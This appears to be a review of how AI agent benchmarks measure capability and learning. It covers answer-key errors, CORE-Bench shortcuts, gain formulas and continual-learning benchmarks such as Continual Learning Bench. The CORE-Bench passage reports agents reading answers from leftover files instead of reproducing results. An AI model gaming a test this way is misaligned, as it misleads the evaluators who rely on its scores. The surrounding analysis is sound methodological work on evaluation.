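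Once an agent is good enough, its disagreements with the answer key become evidence against the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several of them. When the researchers consulted the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

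With only 50 problems, each uncorrected error would have lowered Astra's score by two points. Readers might well have concluded that AI could not yet solve those physics problems. The researchers found these errors because Astra's answers differed from the key. This method would not reveal mistakes that an agent and an expert both make, so some of those may remain.

The repair also took fairly little effort, since the experts could recheck a day's work. The same repair would take far more effort for a problem that takes a specialist a year. Benchmark makers could instead have several strong agents vote on the answer, but agents trained on similar material may share mistakes, and a score would then partly measure agreement with other agents.

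### CORE-Bench after saturation

Some benchmark faults become visible only when agents are capable enough to encounter them. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results by running its code and answering questions about the output. After one agent came close to a perfect score, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, searched the records of agents' runs for anything suspicious. Among the benchmark's 45 tasks, they found 15 errors, including wrong answers and unsolvable tasks, and 20 tasks with shortcuts that let an agent read the answer from a file left over from an earlier run instead of reproducing the results. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter the errors or use the shortcuts.

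After the corrections, the best agents still scored at or near the maximum. The new version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new. The best agent solved all 39, and several others missed only one. A separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, tested whether the high scores depended on the original fields. Two of the 12 agents tested on it solved every task, and the top five were statistically indistinguishable. This set is too small to rule out a moderate drop, however, because the 95% interval for an agent that solves all 19 tasks extends down to 83%.

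Nadgir and colleagues argue against retiring a benchmark as soon as its accuracy saturates, because six other things are still worth measuring.

| What remains to measure | What they found |
|---|---|
| Validity of the tasks | 15 task errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts |
| Generalisation to other fields | Accuracy saturated on the 19 new tasks as well |
| Efficiency | GPT-5.3-Codex matched one version of GPT-5.4 at 97.4% and cost about 60% less |
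| Reliability | Agents passed 93% of repeated runs but rated their own confidence at 32% on average |
| Model and harness | GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in one harness and 51.3% in another |
| Benefit to human researchers | People took 2.1 times as long without an agent |

Equal scores can also reflect different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions. Five of the 25 sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit, so the agent's true benefit may be larger than measured. But the participants were also researchers on the study and knew when they had help, which could have inflated the measured benefit.

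Learning is not one of the six, although the researchers had the human participants work through their papers in random order so that practice would not distort the comparison.

### Predicting ability from solved tasks

A pass mark leaves out most of what happened during a task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to use that information by predicting a model's performance on hard tasks from the full transcripts of easy tasks it solved.

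The researchers simulated saturation using existing models. They grouped the models by half-year of release and used each group as references for predicting the next. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The researchers kept only transcripts of correct solutions from these tasks, so scores could not distinguish the models. They then used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates model ability and task difficulty together, to measure each new model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks.

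Pairwise judging predicted ability best. In this method, a language model judges which of two transcripts shows more ability, and the researchers use the known abilities of the reference models to convert many such judgements into an estimate. Over 16 new models, the mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. Three other methods, including one that scored a single transcript at a time, were not reliably better than the baseline overall.

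The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A forecast that continued the recent trend would be a stricter comparison. The advantage of pairwise judging was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, and not in science or mathematics when each was analysed separately.

Pairwise judging failed worst in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It underestimated their ability in mathematics by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error for these models was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period, and hiding the reasoning from the judge only reduced it to 3.37. Developers and regulators would most want a warning when ability jumps suddenly, so the method isn't yet a safe replacement for harder tests. It also depends on answer keys, both to select the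 correct solutions and to measure ability on the harder tasks.

### Proof checkers, simulators and open-ended scores

One alternative is for benchmarks to stop using human answers altogether. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it accepts any valid proof, including one that no person has thought of. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which AI agents solved in 2026 and for which OpenAI released a formal proof. Nobody could have written an answer key for that problem in advance. Simulators offer a similar advantage, since the rules of a simulated game or business determine what follows from each action. Some benchmarks, such as EdgeBench, use open-ended scores, which reward a better result instead of a match with a known one.

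Grading by program avoids the limits of a human-written answer key for each question, so an agent can outperform the people who wrote the test and still receive credit. It also costs little per attempt, which matters when observing hundreds of attempts in a row. But no program can fully check a legal memo or a marketing plan, so the Continual Learning Exam grades its professional assignments against rubrics that people wrote.

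But people still have to design the task and the score, and automatic grading doesn't prevent mistakes in that design. The script that looked for a drug's name in a list of chemical structures ran automatically, as did the tests that rejected working code in SWE-bench Verified. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers to avoid needing a language model as a grader. They later found that two of their questions hadn't fully specified the conventions for the answer, so they had to accept every convention the agents had used. If a formal statement contained a similar mistake, a proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

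A faulty rule in a shared simulator can affect every run, whereas a wrong answer key affects only one question. Capable agents are also likely to find the faulty rule, as they found the leftover files in CORE-Bench. But an auditor has only one set of rules to examine instead of 731 separate sets of tests. Where a simulator or checker exists, that benefit probably outweighs the risk.

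## Measures that separate learning from starting ability

To measure learning, a tester has to compare two performances by the same system, one after more experience than the other. Grading a single performance isn't enough, even if the grader is flawless. Some benchmarks compare runs with and without memory. Others compare early and late attempts within one run, or a long practice run with a short one. The choice of comparison matters because the two performances may also differ in ways unrelated to experience.

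### Gain and normalized gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system on the same series of tasks with and without its memory. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may send the database up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries that it didn't need. The gain on each question is the stateful score minus the stateless score, as it was for agents A and B. The normalized gain divides the average gain by the headroom of the stateless run:

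normalized gain = (mean stateful score − mean stateless score) / (maximum score − mean stateless score)

Suppose the maximum score is 1. With memory, a system's average number of queries per question falls from 9 to 6.75, and its score rises from 0.40 to 0.55. Its normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, which means it closed a quarter of the distance to the maximum. A second system's score rises from 0.70 to 0.75, so its normalized gain is 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17, or a sixth of the distance.

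Suppose experience lets a system recover a fixed fraction h of the score it would otherwise lose. A system with a stateless score of x then reaches x + h(1 − x). Its gain, h(1 − x), shrinks as x rises even though the system learns equally well. Dividing the gain by 1 − x leaves h, which does not depend on x. The division also lets Asawa and colleagues average over series with different units, such as poker winnings and forecasting accuracy.

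Physics teachers have used the same fraction, called the normalized gain, for decades. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) surveyed 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students, comparing class averages on a test of concepts before and after each course. Classes that started with higher scores tended to have smaller raw gains (correlation −0.49) and higher final scores (+0.55). The normalized gain had almost no correlation with the starting score (+0.02), so Hake considered it a fairer way to compare courses. It averaged 0.23 in 14 traditional courses and 0.48 in 48 courses that had students discuss problems and get immediate feedback.

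Hake had to compare students' scores from before and after a course, because the same student can't both take the course and not take it. With an agent, a tester can switch memory off and compare results with and without it on every task in the series. This makes the stateless run, the one without memory, a better baseline than a pre-test.

### Early and late attempts

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, had agents play 20 newly invented text games, each for five or ten episodes. They express each score as a percentage of a reference score for the game. The learning gain is

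learning gain = mean of the last k scores − mean of the first k scores

where k is 2 for a five-episode game and 3 for a ten-episode game. The learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores.

For scores of 20, 30, 45, 50 and 55, the last two average 52.5 and the first two average 25, so the learning gain is 27.5. To find the slope, weight each score by its distance from the middle episode and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

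(−2 × 20 − 1 × 30 + 0 × 45 + 1 × 50 + 2 × 55) / 10 = 9 points per episode

Learning gain and slope aren't interchangeable. A steady rise of 5 points per episode is always a slope of 5, but it produces a learning gain of 15 over five episodes and 35 over ten. Both measures also understate very fast learning. An agent that scores 20 and then 55 four times makes all its improvement after one episode, but its learning gain is only 17.5 and its slope is 7. Its average score is 48, compared with 40 for the slower learner, so a tester should report the average as well.

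*EvaLearn* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 182 sequences, each with seven related problems, such as sliding puzzles of different sizes. Before each new problem, the model receives its earlier answers and feedback on them. The benchmark has five measures. In the table, yₘ is 1 if the answer at position m is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The example is a model that gets problems 3, 5, 6 and 7 right.

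| Measure | Formula for one sequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (y₁ + … + y₇) / 7 | 57% |
| Slope of the accuracy curve | Σ(m − 4)yₘ / 28 | 17.9 points per position |
| First correct position | Smallest m with yₘ = 1, or 8 if there is none | 3 |
| Longest streak | Most consecutive correct answers | 3 |
| Accuracy after warm-up | Share correct after leaving out the first K problems | 75% for K = 3 |

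The benchmark reports averages over all sequences. Only the slope compares early with late performance, and the other four measures mix learning with starting ability. For example, if two models learn nothing but one has a 50% chance on every problem and the other has a 90% chance, the first correct position will average about 2.0 for the weaker model and 1.1 for the stronger one. In a conference presentation of the work, Dou and colleagues add another measure meant to discount what the model already knew when it gives its first correct answer. They also compare accuracy in sequence with accuracy on isolated problems, which is a gain in the sense used by Asawa and colleagues.

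### Long and short practice runs

Early scores are a poor baseline if the agent spends its first attempts exploring. An agent that deliberately tries bad moves to understand a game lowers its early scores and so raises its learning gain.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by using a separate run as the baseline. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models repeatedly play an obscure card-based board game with 21 objectives. In a standard run of ten playthroughs, the first eight are for practice and only the last two count. In the short, or "ablated", run, the model gets two playthroughs, and its instructions are to score as high as possible immediately. Then

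ablated learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in the long run − best of the two in the short run

If a model reaches 12 objectives after practice and 9 without it, its ablated learning score is 3 objectives. Each run's score is the better of two playthroughs, so neither has the advantage of extra attempts.

A model can still learn during the short run by using what it found in its first playthrough to improve its second. The measure therefore captures the value of extra practice, which may be less than the total the model learned. It also can't show how the model learned, because both runs allow notes and compaction. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, suggested turning these off, but Epoch AI judged this impractical because models compact their context several times in a single playthrough.

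People can't start again without their memories, so Epoch AI measures human learning by subtracting the best score in the first two playthroughs from the best score in the final two. The players knew their early playthroughs wouldn't count, which could inflate their learning scores. Epoch AI reviewed the game records and found that the players had tried hard from the start, but the human and AI figures still come from different comparisons.

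### Stability and plasticity

Conditions can change while an agent is learning. Halfway through the database questions, Asawa and colleagues rename the tables and reformat the columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. They call each stretch of tasks under constant conditions a variant and split the normalized gain into two parts. Stability is the part from the first task of each variant, when the agent can use only older experience. Plasticity is the part from the remaining tasks, after the agent has received some feedback under the new conditions.

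Let f be the share of tasks that come first in a variant, G₁ the mean gain on those tasks, G₂ the mean gain on the others, and H the headroom of the stateless run. Then

stability = f × G₁ / H

plasticity = (1 − f) × G₂ / H

and the two add up to the normalized gain. Take a series of 12 tasks in three variants of four, with a headroom of 0.60. If the mean gain is 0.06 on the three opening tasks and 0.18 on the other nine, stability is 0.25 × 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.025 and plasticity is 0.75 × 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.225. The total is 0.25, the same as for the first system in the database example.

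An agent can have a low stability figure without forgetting. The benchmark's series on monitoring radio signals has 90 tasks in only three variants, so stability would make up just one thirtieth of the gain even if memory helped equally on every task. The opening tasks also include the first task of the whole run, when the agent has no earlier experience to use. Plasticity includes gains from older knowledge that still helps after the first task of a variant. Comparing G₁ with G₂ directly (0.06 with 0.18 in the example) is clearer than comparing the two shares.

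### Conditions for a valid series

None of these formulas can find learning in a series that offers nothing to learn. Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for a series.

- **Headroom:** without experience of the series, any system should score well below the maximum. General training must not be enough to supply the missing knowledge.
- **Shared hidden structure:** the tasks must have regularities in common that the instructions don't state. In the database, for example, a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products.
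- **Informative feedback:** earlier tasks must produce observations, such as error messages or test results, from which the agent can work out the structure.

People have to check these conditions, so a learning benchmark needs annotation work just as end-to-end benchmarks do. Two of the researchers reviewed each series, and then two or three specialists in the field judged whether it was realistic and whether experience should help. Each specialist spent about two hours per round of review.

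Asawa and colleagues argue that the conditions rule out running tasks from an ordinary benchmark one after another, though this would take less work. Benchmark makers choose tasks that are varied and independent, so solving one reveals little about the next. The tasks also test knowledge and skills from training, so a strong enough model can do well on all of them without learning anything during the run.

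*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a test case for this argument. It has five series of 100 tasks, taken from existing benchmarks in law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. A language model judged which tasks might help with which others, and easier tasks were placed first. Three models did better on tasks in sequence than on isolated tasks in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, so chaining tasks can produce a gain.

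It is less clear what the models learned. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions that required an exact match rose from 0.32 to 0.86, while its score on answers graded by rubric rose from 0.40 to 0.52. Feedback probably taught the model what form of answer the grader would accept. The model would then have learned something real, but more about the marking than about medicine. Keeping only the earlier conversation and feedback also worked about as well, on average, as letting the model build a library of reusable skills. Asawa and colleagues therefore go too far in ruling out chained tasks altogether, but a tester who uses them won't know in advance what a gain represents.

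### Difficulty and task order

Guan and colleagues order their tasks from easy to hard, and Gain corrects for the rising difficulty. The learning gain and slope correct for difficulty only when the agent plays exactly the same game each time. In half of the games in *Learn2Play Bench*, the characters or layout change between episodes, so a harder layout near the end would hide some learning. EvaLearn's slope depends on problems being equally hard, on average, at each position.

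Subtracting the score of an agent without memory doesn't remove the effect of task order on learning itself. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents with memory on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites whose default order runs roughly from easy to hard. An agent without memory passed about 75% of the tasks at the start and fewer than 40% after task 150. ReasoningBank, a memory method that stores lessons from successes and failures, raised the average score by 1.5 points in the default order. When they shuffled the tasks, it lowered the score by 4.5 points.

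A gain therefore describes how a system does on tasks in a particular order. Asawa and colleagues partly deal with this by averaging over five stateful runs and, where the design allows, shuffling the tasks within each variant. They keep the order of the variants fixed because the changes between them are part of the test.

The first task can have an especially large effect on measures of learning. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026), a study of models that forecast motion, tests all 24 orders of four tasks. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in two common measures, and the choice of first task accounted for at least 90% of that effect. One of the measures, backward transfer, compares later performance on a task with performance just after the model learned it. Because the study averages this comparison over every later stage, the first task's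 initial result makes up 11/18 of the baseline, so a poor initial result can look like a large later improvement. The learning gain has a similar weakness, since the first episode makes up half of its baseline in a five-episode game.

### Headroom and weak baselines

Normalized gain corrects for the limited room for improvement near the maximum score, but the correction depends on knowing the true maximum. Suppose the highest attainable score in the earlier example is 0.8 instead of 1, perhaps because of grading faults. The normalized gain is then 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.38 for the system that rose from 0.40 to 0.55 and 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.50 for the one that rose from 0.70 to 0.75, which reverses their order. *Learn2Play Bench* discloses the uncertainty in its reference scores, which are exact for 14 of its 20 games. The four games with only estimated references carry a third of the total weight.

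The fraction is also larger for a loss than for a gain between the same two scores. A rise from 0.85 to 0.90 is a normalized gain of 0.33, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is a normalized loss of 0.50. An average over several systems or series can therefore be negative even when the rises and falls in points cancel out. An alternative called normalized change divides a loss by the starting score instead, so the same fall becomes a loss of 0.06.

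Later research has also cast doubt on Hake's finding that normalized gain is independent of the starting score. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) examined results from 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalized gain favours groups with high starting scores. They compared it with Cohen's d, which divides the rise in score by the standard deviation of the students' scores. This works for a class, but a single agent has no group of scores to calculate the standard deviation from. A tester could use the variation between the agent's own runs, but then an agent would get a higher value simply for being more consistent.

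Weak baselines cause the opposite problem. In the *Continual Learning Bench* series on epidemiological studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest total score of 12 systems, −0.78, but the largest gain, 0.80, which implies a stateless total of about −1.58. The same model in a simpler harness had a stateless total of about 0.58. The low baseline therefore came from the notepad harness or bad luck, not the model alone, and most of the apparent learning was recovery from an unusually poor start.

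As a safeguard, Asawa and colleagues also report a normalized reward, which replaces the system's own stateless score with that of a fixed model, GPT-5.4:

normalized reward = (mean stateful score − reference score) / (maximum score − reference score)

A poor stateless run can't raise this figure. But normalized reward includes starting ability, so it is useful only alongside the gain.

A gain can shrink when the baseline improves. The original study of ReasoningBank reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. With a newer model, Ye and colleagues found a rise from 54.8% to 56.3% on all 812 tasks. As a fraction of the possible improvement, assuming a maximum of 100%, the gain fell from 0.14 to 0.03, so reduced headroom doesn't explain the whole difference. The newer model may have started with much of the information that the older one had to write down.

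| Measure | Tasks of unequal difficulty | Little headroom | Weak baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Corrects for them | Shrinks | Rises |
| Normalized gain | Corrects for them | Corrects for it, but becomes noisier | Rises, though proportionally less |
| Learning gain and slope | Correct for them only if the same game repeats | Shrink | Rise |
| EvaLearn's slope | Corrects for them if every position is equally hard on average | Shrinks | Rises |
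| Ablated learning score | Corrects for them, since both runs use the same game | Shrinks | Rises, but exploration doesn't lower the baseline |

### Noise in differences

The difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so when the scores are independent and equally noisy, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of either one. Dividing the difference by a small headroom increases the error further. Suppose a system attempts 100 pass-or-fail tasks in each condition and has a true normalized gain of 0.25. If its stateless score is 0.40, the standard error of the normalized gain is about 0.10. If its stateless score is 0.90, the standard error is about 0.35, and a tester would need 11 times as many tasks to get the same precision.

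Even that calculation is optimistic for a stateful run, because it treats the tasks as independent. Early luck can change the agent's notes and so affect every later task. In 17 of 24 comparisons, Ye and colleagues found that scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On 180 WebArena tasks involving the coding site GitLab, scores differed by up to 4.4 points across three runs without memory and by up to 7.8 across three runs with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank's average gain of 1.5 points over the whole benchmark was not statistically significant. Adding tasks to a single run doesn't solve this, so Ye and colleagues recommend several complete runs in random orders.

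The stateless run needs repeating too. Asawa and colleagues run it only once for each system and series, on the grounds that order can't affect it, but a model's output varies even when the order stays the same. In their results for individual series, each gain has the same standard error as the corresponding reward, so the reported errors leave out the noise in the stateless baseline. If single stateless runs vary as much as stateful ones, the true standard error is about 2.4 times the reported one. If they vary half as much, it is 1.5 times the reported one.

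A control that can't learn gives a direct estimate of the noise. Li and colleagues include an agent that forgets everything between episodes, so its learning gain should be close to zero. It was +0.3 points with Kimi K3, −0.1 with GPT-5 Mini and −5.1 with Claude Opus 5. Harder layouts in later episodes may explain part of the Claude Opus 5 result, but a learning gain of a few points in this benchmark is by itself weak evidence of learning.

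EvaLearn's slopes are uncertain for the same reason. Dou and colleagues describe one model as showing meaningful learning on puzzles that require a sequence of steps, because its accuracy rose by 1.89 points per position. But there are only 17 sequences of this type, so if the answers are independent, the standard error is about 2.3 points, which is larger than the slope. Slopes calculated over all 182 sequences are much more reliable, with standard errors of about 0.7 points.

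Psychologists have long known about this difficulty. Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby, whose work Nissen and colleagues discuss, advised researchers to avoid gain scores when they could ask the question another way. In psychology, reliability is the share of the variation between test-takers that isn't noise. If two equally variable scores each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, the reliability of their difference is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A leaderboard that ranks systems by gain can therefore be much less reliable than the two sets of scores it is calculated from.

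### Prior knowledge that looks like learning

Subtraction removes the effect of knowledge that an agent uses equally in both runs, but not of knowledge that it recalls only after a few attempts. If an agent recognises a published game in its third episode and remembers a winning strategy from its training data, its scores will rise just as if it had worked out the strategy by playing. No formula in this section distinguishes the two cases, so the tasks have to be designed to prevent such recall.

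The benchmarks take different precautions against prior knowledge. Epoch AI chose a game that few people have written about. Asawa and colleagues disguise the names and formats in their database. Li and colleagues go furthest by inventing rules that contradict common sense. In one of their games, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. An agent that relies on what it knows about offices will do badly until it pays attention to the feedback.

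An invented rule stays unfamiliar only until descriptions of the game enter the training data of new models. Stateless scores can help detect this. If a new model does far better than earlier ones on its first attempt at a rule that nobody could reasonably guess, it has probably seen the rule before, and its later improvement is no longer good evidence of learning.

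## Experiments on sequences of related tasks

Giving an agent a sequence of related tasks is the most direct test of learning, because what it learns on one task can help with the next. Early experiments, from 2024 and 2025, used models that developers have since replaced. Two benchmarks from 2026 test far more capable agents. Continual Learning Bench is designed to separate learning from ability, and the Continual Learning Exam to resemble professional work.

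### Early designs

In *StreamBench*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) turned seven existing datasets into streams by shuffling each one and giving an agent the questions one at a time. After each answer, they told the agent only whether it was right. In their best method for a single agent, the harness stored the agent's correct answers and added up to 16 of the most similar ones to the context for each new question. Showing agents their wrong answers, labelled as wrong, often made the agents perform worse.

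The largest gains came in medical diagnosis, where the agent chose among 49 diseases for 1,764 patients. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 92.0%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 47.6% to 66.2%. The stronger model seemed to learn more on this task, since its error rate fell by 73% and the weaker model's by 35%. On HotpotQA, however, GPT-4o gained 1.5 points, while Claude 3 Haiku, which started 24 points lower, gained 9.9. Across all seven datasets, the five models' average gains ranged from 6.3 to 9.1 points, with no clear relation to their starting scores.

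GPT-4o achieved about 60% of its gain in diagnosis without accumulating experience. It scored 83.5% when Wu and colleagues gave it the same 16 worked examples for every patient.

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has 1,396 tasks, most of them written from scratch. Each task uses several named skills, such as grouping the rows of a table or changing a file's permissions, and later tasks reuse skills from earlier ones. The harness added the agent's most recent successful attempts to its context. On the database tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 19% with no past attempts and 78% with 64 of them. Qwen2.5 32B scored 82% with no past attempts and scored lower whenever they were included.

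Strong models can still have something to learn, since Llama 3.1 70B improved from 81% to 90%. The small model's large gain is harder to interpret. A single successful example more than doubled its score, to 41%, so it may have lacked the expected format or procedure more than knowledge of databases.

*EvaLearn* tested nine models on 648 problems, first in isolation and then in 182 sequences with feedback. Five models did better in sequence and four did worse. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 54.3% to 64.8%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 55.7% to 46.4%. The correlation between starting accuracy and gain across the nine models is about −0.4, which chance could easily produce with so few models. Results also varied by the kind of problem, with GPT-4o gaining 18.0 points in mathematics and losing 2.7 in logic.

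A model's starting score was a poor guide to how much it would learn, and that finding has held up. The scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Six series with hidden structure

Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026. It has six series of tasks, each from a different field, with 301 tasks in total. They shorten the name to CL-Bench, but the full name avoids confusion with CL-bench, an unrelated benchmark that tests whether a model can apply new knowledge placed in its context.

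| Series | Tasks | What the agent does | Hidden structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Reports which parts of a radio band are in use | The full set of 13 channels, including silent ones |
| Software repair | 19 | Fixes bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code is and how to run its tests |
| Epidemiology | 20 | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients | Risk factors common to five differently coded studies |
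| Database questions | 40 | Answers questions about product reviews | Naming and formatting conventions |
| Poker | 120 | Plays hands against rule-following opponents | Each opponent's fixed strategy |
| Sales forecasting | 12 | Forecasts demand at three furniture stores | Constant growth rates and price effects |

The specialists who validated each series also gave comments that led to changes in the tasks.

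The study covers 12 systems built from five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The simplest harness keeps the full history of the run in the model's context. Another gives the model a notepad to revise as it works. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones for the next step. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each task. The two commercial coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, keep one long conversation and compact it as it grows. Each system made five stateful runs of every series, except Codex, which ran most series only once because of its cost.

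### A database that changes halfway

In the database series, for example, the researchers took 50,000 products from each of three Amazon categories (office products, electronics and musical instruments) and put them, with their reviews, into ten tables. They made the database confusing in ways that real company databases often are. Column names are short and cryptic, such as "prc" for price. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments has no table of subcategories, so a query that works for one category may fail for another. One column of average ratings is out of date and mostly empty.

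The eighth question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent can count them with one query if it has kept the facts that electronics is group "g2", that its reviews are in a table called g2_reviews, and that "vrf" equals 1 for a verified purchase. Since the budget is 15 queries, it scores 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. An agent without memory may need three queries because it has to rediscover these facts, for a score of 0.80. A wrong answer scores zero however few queries the agent used.

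After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. Electronics gets a new price column, but the old column stays, with the old prices. A new column for verified purchases in office products is only 70% full. The dates of musical instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original dates disappear. An old table of attributes gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it.

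These changes are more likely to mislead an agent than a simple renaming. A query on a missing table produces an error, so the agent can tell that something has changed. But a query on the old price column still runs and returns a plausible number, so an agent that trusts its notes can quickly give a wrong answer. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often kept early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

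All 12 systems nevertheless had a positive gain on this series. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code did best, scoring 22.1 out of 40 with memory and 8.2 without it. Memory saved queries, but much of its benefit came from helping agents reach a correct answer at all. For the top-ranked system overall, Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, the stateless score often fell to zero, which means the agent had answered wrongly or run out of queries.

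### Where agents learned

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest average normalized gain over the six series, at 25.4% of the headroom. Gains differed widely between series. The table shows the normalized gain on each series for four systems, calculated from the published totals. The last column shows how many of the 12 systems did better with memory than without it.

| Series | Sonnet 4.6, full history | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | GPT-5.4, full history | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | Systems that gained |
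|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 65% | 57% | 42% | 12 |
| Database questions | 25% | 44% | 24% | 36% | 12 |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 35% | 38% | 20% | 12 |
| Software repair | 23% | 6% | 7% | 27% | 8 |
| Epidemiology | 7% | −13% | −2% | −3% | 5 |
| Poker | 3% | 7% | −4% | −2% | 7 |
| Average | 25.4% | 23.9% | 20.1% | 20.2% | |

Sales forecasting, the shortest series at 12 tasks, accounts for nearly half of the best system's average. Without it, the average would be about 16%.

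In the three series where every system gained, an agent can improve a lot by keeping what it has already seen. In the sales series, each task shows the past year's sales for one store, and the older records then disappear. An agent that saves the old files soon has several years of data from all three stores, and it can also reuse its forecasting program. In radio monitoring, a transmitter may fall silent for many scans, but an agent that remembers the channel can still report it. In the database series, an agent benefits from remembering what the columns mean.

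Poker is harder because an agent has to infer an opponent's strategy from a few dozen hands in which luck also plays a part, and an agent that infers wrongly can do worse than one that infers nothing. The opponents follow fixed rules. One, for instance, calls every bet and never folds. A player who knew those rules would win 9.49 big blinds a hand on average (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). The most successful system won 2.9. Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 without any memory, only 2.8 with its full history, and 1.0 with a notepad.

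The epidemiology tasks were harder still. The agent has to learn about an invented disease from five studies, each with its own variable names and a biased sample of patients. It must work out which variables mean the same thing and combine the evidence. In one run, an agent had relevant notes from earlier studies when it reached the fifteenth task, but it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to "a different study schema" and submitted the same three survival estimates for all of them. It scored 0.005, when the attainable average was 0.162.

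This series may be a poor test of learning, however, because the agent receives no scores between tasks and can learn only by noticing where the studies agree. The specialists judged the structure learnable, and the researchers calculated the maximum from the true survival model, but neither the judgment nor the calculation shows that any learner could find the structure from the evidence in 20 tasks. Until some system does, a low gain could be due to a fault in either the agents or the series.

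Agents also overreacted to recent feedback. After scoring 0.945 on a sales forecast, one agent concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, 0.936, it decided that its forecast had been too low and predicted growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. Neither score justified such a large change, and the earlier years of data would have given a steadier estimate.

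The 25.4% figure also understates the best system's share of the attainable improvement, because some of the maximum scores are out of reach. A perfect score on the database series requires answering every question without a query. In software repair, it requires fixing every bug in one step. In radio monitoring, the agent would have to report channels from the first scan that have hardly begun to transmit. If every database question needs at least one query, the 44% for Claude Code becomes 48%. The corrections for the other two series could be larger, but nobody has worked out what an ideal learner would score on them.

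### Full history and dedicated memory

Asawa and colleagues emphasise that the simplest harness, which keeps the full history, beat systems built specifically to manage memory. With Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 25.4% with the full history and 18.2% with the notepad. With GPT-5.4, it was 20.1% with the full history, 8.6% with ACE and 7.8% with the notepad. ACE was also the most expensive system, at about $63 for a full run, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with the full history.

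The results suggest that no dedicated memory system clearly beat the full history, and some did much worse, but they don't establish that full history is best in general. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history's gain of 20.2% at the same cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than the full history, at 9.4% against 6.2%. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 with its full history is plus or minus 9.1 points, not counting noise in the stateless baseline.

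The series are also short enough to favour keeping a full record of past tasks. After 40 database questions, an agent can often still fit the whole record into its context, which it couldn't do after months of work. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their series are shorter than many real deployments, and explain that longer ones would cost more and be harder to validate.

On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Asawa and colleagues list the same average gain, 24.1%, for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, so it isn't certain which ranked first.

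More capable models did not reliably learn more. With the full history, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2% and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%. Two pairs of models are not much evidence, but the results are consistent with the early studies. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

### Ladders of professional assignments

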